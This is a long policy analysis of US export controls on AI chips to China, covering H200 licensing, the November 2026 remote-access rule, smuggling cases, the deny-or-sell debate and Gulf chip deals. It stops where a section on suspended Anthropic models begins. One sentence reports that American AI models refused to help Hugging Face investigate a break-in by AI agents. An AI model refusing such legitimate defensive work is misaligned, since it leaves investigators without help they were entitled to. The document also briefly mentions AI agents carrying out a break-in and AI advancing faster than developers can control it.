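On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP and faster memory. The change took effect in January 2026, when BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second, so it leaves out Nvidia's newer B200. It comes with several conditions, most of which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026):

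- The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers.
- Sales of a given chip to China may amount to at most half of what the company has sold to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance and security.

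The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. Trump had said the United States would take 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States to be tested, and the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff when they do. Because the tariff applies to imports, it avoids the ban on taxing exports.

BIS can check performance, volume and testing before the chips leave, but tracking what Chinese buyers do with them afterwards is much harder. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, finds the licence terms difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

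### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s legally and rent them to a developer in Beijing, who could train a model on them and download it without any chip entering China. In early 2026 IST described cloud access as the easiest route to computing power for companies that could not import chips.

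Some Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required licences for these sales since 2023. Sellers became less sure that this requirement still applied after the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed in guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied.

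Hundreds of thousands of chips may have passed through this gap in the meantime, according to a single unnamed supply-chain source who spoke to Reuters (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. Data centres could keep using any affected chips they already had.

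### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule, a kind of rule that takes effect while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

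The rule regulates the chips that go into a data centre and does not treat renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications case by case. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that suppliers have to investigate who their customers are, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

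The control also applies after delivery. If the Malaysian company fills its data centre with H100s for local banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase. Building an American chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

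Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would most affect operators that plan to expand or need to replace ageing chips.

Operators may also face legal trouble for having served Chinese clients before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of data centres that did so. Nvidia has warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

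The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption will need a way to check what its client is doing.

Another gap is chips that stay inside the United States, since export law applies when something leaves the country. *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law.

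### How many chips reach the threshold?

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips at which the licence requirement begins, which is about 760 for the H100. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 × 8), so the requirement begins at about 330 chips. Nvidia also sells a slightly faster version in racks of 72 chips. Four racks are just under the threshold, so the requirement begins with the fifth.

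This is a small amount of computing by industry standards. At two kilowatts per chip, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, 330 B200s would use about 0.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. Training Grok 4 on 760 H100s would take about 21 years, even at full speed.

But a cluster of this size is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, a model that drew worldwide attention when the company released it in December 2024. H800s have the same TPP as H100s, so 760 of them would need about five months for the same training.

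A Chinese developer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, but the rule counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Training one model across all ten sites would require such links, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Inference would not, since each site could answer users' questions with its own copy of the model. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs more tightly than it restricts inference.

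The limit will also tighten as chips improve, even if the rule doesn't change. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of up to 60,000 because it works faster with very short numbers, so 200 of them reach the threshold. An operator whose Chinese business is below the limit today could exceed it by replacing old chips with the same number of new ones.

### New licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will reach unauthorised users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

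Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. An American cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor can therefore keep receiving chips, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a licence and wait. Malaysia may host as many data centres as before, but American companies will probably own more of them. The exemption does not cover renting out computing, so both operators need a licence to serve Chinese clients above the threshold.

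BIS is also putting pressure on the governments of these countries. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the US export system. Import restrictions could reduce sales of goods unrelated to computing for a country that fails to police its data centres.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design AI chips and have them made abroad. In 2024, processors from TSMC were found in Huawei's Ascend chips, although TSMC was barred from supplying Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or other evidence shows that it is not. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Chris McGuire, a former State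 Department official, had complained in May that factories no longer had to look hard enough for Chinese shell companies among their customers.

### Diversion and enforcement

Diversion means delivering a controlled chip to someone who could not have bought it legally. Nanos and colleagues estimated in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure includes servers and cooling, it is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, or for B200s equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips at the end of 2025, which ranged up to 1.6 million.

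Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of this gap could have arisen without smuggling. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

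Prices are better evidence. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Licensed H200s might be just as expensive, but they have to go through the United States for testing, so it would be odd to route them through Malaysia. Still, it is impossible to tell from an average price how many chips there were or who broke the law, and the 1.5-gigawatt total also rests on private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow is re-exports from the United States.

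The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's larger customers. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all the laws that apply to its shipments (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

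On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The companies now need a licence for any item covered by US export law, with a presumption of denial. The department acted because of a "significant risk" of diversion and made no finding that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). This lower standard lets the department act before prosecutors can prove a crime.

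The US government still acted slowly. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted the company on the list for months, but the decision was up to the Commerce Department. The listing will make it harder for Megaspeed to get parts and updates for the chips it has, but it will not recover any chips that have already reached China.

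Companies reacted faster to the November measures. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. If these reports are right, suppliers and lenders have gone further than the rule requires, since it allows shipments under licence.

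Trade negotiations also affect enforcement. The Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule that would have extended the list automatically to any company at least half owned by listed ones. China had objected strongly to the rule, and BIS suspended it as part of the autumn 2025 truce. Without the rule, BIS has to name subsidiaries one by one, and the owners of a listed company can set up a new one under another name. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the truce is due to end.

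## Should a leading state deny chips to its rival or sell them?

In January 2026 the US government began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. That policy rests on the theory that withholding chips pushes China to make its own, so the United States should sell them and keep its rival dependent. In November the government moved to stop Chinese companies renting similar chips abroad, which rests on the opposite theory that advanced chips would help China catch up in AI, so the United States should withhold them.

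According to CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, the White House assumes that it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still considers denial feasible. The best-known advocates on each side have money at stake. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argues for selling chips, which would bring Nvidia revenue. Anthropic, which competes with cheaper Chinese models, argues for denial. Semafor reported that Anthropic was already asking for stronger controls in March 2025, unlike Microsoft and Nvidia.

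Even so, open support for selling China the best chips is recent. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy that March, no major technology company suggested such sales, according to Phenomenal World (2025). A few months later the administration reversed its restriction on the H20, and a group of security experts and former Trump officials called the decision a strategic misstep in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

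### The case for denial

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives the full argument for denial. It argues that compute limits how capable a country's AI can be, that China cannot soon replace American chips with its own, that the United States and its allies can enforce controls, and that a lead held over the next few years will matter a great deal. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

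Anthropic supports the claim about compute by pointing to the past decade, when most of the improvement in AI came from using more compute. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang writes that the United States has about seven times China's compute but that its models are only six to nine months ahead.

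This is partly because Chinese developers have found ways to use less compute. Chan describes several in testimony to a House committee. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek designed a less compute-intensive form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the ones before it, and the Chinese company Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has its own version for very long documents.

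Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes compute. The methods also spread. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, notes that American labs now rely on several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. A published method lets everyone do more with each chip, so it helps the country with more chips at least as much as its rival.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the harder objection that China doesn't need as many chips as America, only enough in one place to train a competitive model. CSIS judged that China had enough to match a training run on about 100,000 chips and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it estimated that by 2030, on current trends, training one frontier model would take millions. Denying China chips therefore does more to stop it training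 a good model at the end of the decade than to stop it training one today.

### Can China make enough chips itself?

Forecasts of Chinese chip output are very low. One that Anthropic cites has Huawei producing 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing. If Nvidia's rose 2.5-fold over the year, in line with recent growth in the compute added worldwide, those percentages would mean that Huawei's rose by a quarter.

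David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, uses a still lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. That estimate puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of the American total of 6.89 million. The figure is probably lower because it compares Huawei with the whole American industry, including Google and Amazon, while the other estimate compares it with Nvidia alone.

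Chinese chipmakers have more trouble with quantity than with quality. A single Ascend 910C comes fairly close to Nvidia's H100 of 2022, but making millions of them is much harder. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so they print fine circuits with older equipment, and Chinese companies cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict the older machines too, along with the servicing that keeps them running.

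Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese companies have begun running strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and its domestic competitor Cambricon, and have trained some models on domestic chips. Inference is easier to move to domestic chips than training because it doesn't need thousands of chips to work together without failing.

The low output also shows how much China still depends on foreign chips. Huawei makes a few percent as much compute as Nvidia, but Chinese companies have about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Imported, smuggled and rented American chips account for much of the gap between those two ratios, so closing those routes would hurt China.

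### Can the controls hold?

Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument for denial. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion in suspicious server trade in 2026. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic's paper describes these failures in detail and cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs in Southeast Asian data centres.

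Anthropic concludes that governments should close the gaps, but a sceptic could just as well conclude that gaps will always open. The Cold War offers the sceptic some support. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Mastanduno (2025) finds that conditions for cooperation were better then than they are today, yet CoCom still caused tensions and jealousies that disrupted American alliances. He expects similar conflicts as chip controls expand and enforcement weakens.

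The supply of AI chips is easier to police in one respect than most Cold War trade was, because so few companies make them. A government cannot watch every warehouse in Malaysia, but it can put pressure on Nvidia, TSMC and a handful of server makers. The November measures led suppliers to halt deliveries to whole countries, which shows how quickly this pressure can work when the US government applies it. The halt also hurt legitimate buyers in those countries, and their governments will remember that.

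### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales argue that denying China chips speeds up its self-reliance, while selling them makes it dependent on American suppliers, which gives the United States leverage. They also argue that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead.

There is good evidence that American restrictions changed Chinese priorities. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Huawei has gained more than any other company because Chinese customers who feared losing foreign chips gave it a protected market. Huawei's executives have acknowledged US policy's role. The Cipher Brief concludes that the controls gave the United States time but encouraged a separate Chinese industry.

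It is less clear how much selling chips now would slow China's chip industry. Anthropic points out that China launched its big chipmaking subsidies years before the 2022 controls. Hugging Face finds a correlation between stronger controls and faster Chinese production, but both were rising over the same period, as was Chinese demand for AI chips. The Institute for Progress expects H200 sales to add to China's supply of compute but do little to slow its efforts to replace foreign chips.

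Beijing's purchasing rules are the best evidence for this view. In September 2025, according to press reports, Chinese regulators told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In November the government reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. After the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, Chinese customs at first held the chips back, and the government then let selected companies import a first batch.

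Chinese AI companies want American chips, and an executive at one large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that getting them would have a "huge, really huge" effect. But Beijing is limiting what they can buy so that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have customers. A government that wanted the cheapest route to strong AI would not do this. Beijing can protect its chipmakers from Nvidia whether or not the United States restricts exports, and it can allow just enough imports to fill the shortage until domestic output grows.

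China's dependence on American chips therefore lasts only as long as Beijing permits. The American offer to sell may slow Chinese chipmaking slightly, since a company that can get Nvidia's H200 will order fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips. But to keep China dependent, the offer would have to change the plans of a government that has been preparing for a cut-off since the ZTE ban of 2018.

Selling hardware also does little to make customers depend on American AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models can spread by running on American chips and cloud services. This weakens the claim that whoever supplies the chips controls the whole system, and it applies as much to sales in Brazil or Malaysia as to sales in China. It is therefore also a problem for Fedasiuk (2026), who in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*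 recommends exporting compute to everyone except China, and for Anthropic, which wants much the same policy.

### What kind of leverage does a sale give?

A seller's leverage depends on what it can still withhold. The United States can cut off rented computing at once, but it cannot withdraw chips that China already has. The case for keeping China dependent on American computing is therefore strongest for renting compute to Chinese companies, preferably in data centres that American companies run.

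Refusing to sell can also give a state leverage. The United States could trade looser limits on chip exports for rare earths in 2025 only because it had imposed those limits. Each concession uses up part of that leverage.

The quantity sold also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The sale would make China depend on American chips, but it would also raise China's total to about five million, two and a half times what it had.

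Although the H200 is an older design, the Institute for Progress calculates that a Chinese lab could use it to build a training system as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more money. A 2025 study by the institute put the extra cost at 20 percent for the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's then-current chip that the company hoped to sell in China. The study estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 under a complete ban with no smuggling, and less than four times as much if the government approved the B30A. The first figure is much larger than most estimates of the gap because the study compared only the compute added in that year.

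Revenue is a weaker reason to sell while AI chip factories are short of capacity, because Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to someone else and Chinese orders mainly change who gets the chips. A Lawfare article cites Federal Reserve research showing that chip controls reduced the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion, and notes that companies generally spend more on research when they can sell to a bigger market. Lost Chinese sales would matter more if demand elsewhere fell. Even then, the article recommends combining stricter controls with public support for the industry, so that the government pays for some of the research those sales would have funded.

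### How Chinese AI has done under the controls

Chinese models should be falling behind if the controls were working well, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Independent evaluators ranked K3 third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems (Cain 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by AI agents that summer, it used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the American models refused to help.

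Anthropic attributes this closeness to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, Chinese performance is weak evidence of what controls would do without these loopholes. The explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, since any good Chinese model can count as proof of another loophole. It would be fairer to test whether Chinese labs slow down when the loopholes close.

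The shortage is easier to see in what companies can offer their users. In February 2025, soon after its R1 model became famous, DeepSeek stopped selling new credit to developers because it lacked servers. When it resumed, it offered discounts of up to 75 percent for off-peak use. A sudden rush of customers would strain any company, but an American one could rent more chips more easily. Feith notes that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all called access to advanced chips their main constraint.

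This fits with CSIS's point about critical mass. A lab can concentrate its best chips on one training run and produce a model close to the frontier, but then have too few left to serve everyone who wants to use it. Rankings of the best models would not show most of the damage from a chip shortage. For a government that wants to run AI throughout its economy or armed forces, the number of copies it can run may matter as much as the quality of the best model.

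The measures of November 2026 should be a better test. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at DeepSeek and to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the Commerce Department and American AI companies.

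These reports appeared within days of the rule, well before its February deadline for existing data centres. The rule can explain only part of any delay so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic had also made distillation harder and suppliers had begun to act early. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, which is no higher than the top of Wang's range for the current lag. A lag well beyond nine months in late 2027 would be good evidence that denial works. If the lag does not change despite strict enforcement, the claim that compute limits capability will look much weaker.

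### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the China analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compares the two policies quantitatively. It measures the compute gap by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7x in 2027 before narrowing. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, and the gap grows from 6x to 12x in 2027. Rhodium then models two versions of each scenario for 2030, one in which China struggles to expand chip production and one in which it succeeds.

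| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional access | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030, a 17x gap leaves China with about 6, a 5x gap with 20 and a 3x gap with 33. Starting from strict enforcement and slow Chinese chip production, access to American chips adds about 14 units to China's total, and so does success in Chinese chipmaking. US policy and Chinese chip production therefore matter about equally in this model.

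Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead for any given level of Chinese production. But the case for selling is that enforcement would itself raise Chinese production. If this effect were so strong that China succeeded in chipmaking only when the United States enforced its controls, the U.S. lead in 2030 would be 5x under either policy, because Chinese production would grow fast under enforcement and slowly with access to U.S. chips.

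Even on this generous assumption, selling does no better by 2030, and it leaves a smaller American lead in the years before. But it may leave the United States better placed after 2030. Under enforcement, China would have a large chip industry that could keep growing, whereas under access its industry would still be weak and much of its compute would be American. If Chinese companies had rented all of that extra compute, the US government could return the gap to about 17x by closing their accounts, though it could not take back any models they had trained.

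Rhodium considers strict enforcement against smuggling and unregulated renting necessary for either policy to produce these results, because a seller cannot impose useful conditions on customers who can get access elsewhere without them. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the scenarios, since the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. China would then continue building its own industry, while the United States would get neither the full lead from denial nor much leverage from Chinese dependence.

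### Why recursive self-improvement divides the two sides

The choice between a bigger lead before 2030 and a better position afterwards depends on how AI develops in the meantime. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, already happens in part, as when models write code for their developers. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium considers this impossible today but perhaps near.

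Anthropic and many supporters of denial think the first country to develop self-improving AI could gain a decisive lead, possibly within months. In that case, a chip delivered in 2027 is worth far more than one delivered in 2033, and China's future factories matter much less because they would reach full production after the period that matters most. Huang and others who favour selling expect self-improvement to be another step in the normal development of AI. If they are right, the competition will continue for decades, and it would be foolish to deny China chips for a few years' advantage, because doing so would help create a strong competitor in chipmaking.

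More compute could give a state a lead by speeding up its AI research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, roughly estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Speed increases less than compute does because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If research speed grows as a power of compute, these numbers imply an exponent of about 0.5, so a lab needs about four times the compute to double its speed.

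In Rhodium's slow-growth case, enforcement leaves China with less than a third of the compute it would have under transactional access. On Parrack's numbers, Chinese research would then run at a little over half the speed. Over one year, that disadvantage would be serious but recoverable. It could grow every month if faster research produced better AI researchers, which sped up the research again, but most of the disadvantage might disappear if Chinese labs could copy each new American model.

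A research lead also has to turn into power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance, and why it should outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances. Anthropic's best answer is cyberwarfare, where a new model can be useful within weeks. Its paper notes that Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws on its own, and that the Chinese government would have had such a tool first if a Chinese lab had built it. This is a strong reason to value a lead of even a few months, but it doesn't show that the lead would be permanent. Bauschard also asks how China would react if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming lead.

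### Wanting both a slower frontier and tighter controls

Some of the people who most want to slow AI development also want stricter limits on China's chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that self-improvement was making AI advance faster than developers could learn to control it. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. His plan also calls for cooperating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

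The United States is six to nine months ahead, so it cannot slow down for a year or two without being overtaken if its rival keeps going at full speed. Anthropic's policy paper estimates that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could slow the rival and produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would let the United States slow down for about as long as Amodei wants.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two countries' compute. In his calculation, the United States has nine units for every one that China has. If China put half of its compute into research, American developers could match that amount and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much, for running AI in the economy and for defence. They could therefore limit their research and keep their advantage in deployment. But Parrack notes that the calculation fails if export controls fail, and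 that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

*America First* suggests that the United States might be able to slow its AI development without any new controls. If Chinese labs progress mainly by copying American models, a slower American frontier would slow China too. Anthropic itself says that copying explains much of Chinese progress, so this is a fair challenge to its position. But copying can only bring Chinese labs level with the American frontier. Once they had caught up, their speed would depend on their own research, and so on their chips.

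How soon that would happen depends on how much of a model like Kimi K3 comes from American models, which *America First* admits nobody has measured well. Tight controls are insurance in case the share is smaller than Anthropic thinks. They could also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, though Anthropic expects China to negotiate more seriously if it is behind. The US and China took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, while most chip controls were in force, but a hotline is a much smaller concession for China than a limit on its best models would be.

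## Access granted on conditions and withdrawn

Most governments that want American AI get conditional access, in which the supplier sets terms and can later change them or stop supplying. Its aim differs from that of denial. The United States withholds chips from China to hold back Chinese AI, but it is mostly content for Qatar or Britain to become more capable on terms that suit Washington. Conditional access also differs from ordinary trade, in which the seller doesn't care what happens to the goods once the buyer has paid. A refinery that buys a cargo of oil, for example, doesn't have to tell the producer who will burn it.

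Since January 2025 the United States has written and then abandoned a worldwide rule on access to AI compute, made agreements with individual governments, and started a programme to sell complete AI systems abroad.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out. Nearly all other countries could import chips up to a national cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met American security standards could apply for allowances above the cap. The rule also placed export controls on the weights (trained parameters)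 of the most advanced closed models.

The tiers split the European Union, with France and Germany in the first and Poland in the second. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies.

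Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept one part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A later administration could therefore bring back country tiers without first extending its jurisdiction.

### Chips for the Gulf

Under the tiers, a government could look up how much AI compute it was allowed to buy, but now it may have to negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

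Qatar's agreement came a year later, on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives the terms ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The security terms cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. Since deliveries can run for two years, the United States can respond to a breach by withholding undelivered chips.

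The limit is generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. If QAI bought only Nvidia B200s, its share would come to 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the rule's old national cap. The agreement also limits the number of chips, not their computing power, so Qatar can get more computing power from its allowance by waiting for better chips.

The UAE has moved furthest towards free access. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to the UAE government and approved companies, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. Ata writes in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE is the first Arab state in A:5, the export group for trusted partners.

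The reasons the department cited were decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. These had little to do with chip security. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls. If it relaxed them in exchange for help in a war, the UAE's access may depend on how the UAE acts in the next war.

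The UAE's new status doesn't exempt its data centres from the November rule on renting computing to Chinese companies.

### Selling allies the whole system

The third approach covers more than chips. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program. In April 2026, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which had to include hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications.

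On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). American diplomats will offer them to foreign governments from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for companies that want help with a single deal and don't offer the full stack, opened for applications on 30 November.

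The packages are too new to have a record of deliveries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. For a buyer, the greater concern is dependence on a single package. A country that buys only American chips can run other countries' models on them. If it also takes its models, security and applications from an American consortium, it has more to replace when relations worsen.

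Companies were still preparing their applications, due by 30 June, when the US government gave foreign buyers a demonstration of that risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their computer systems.

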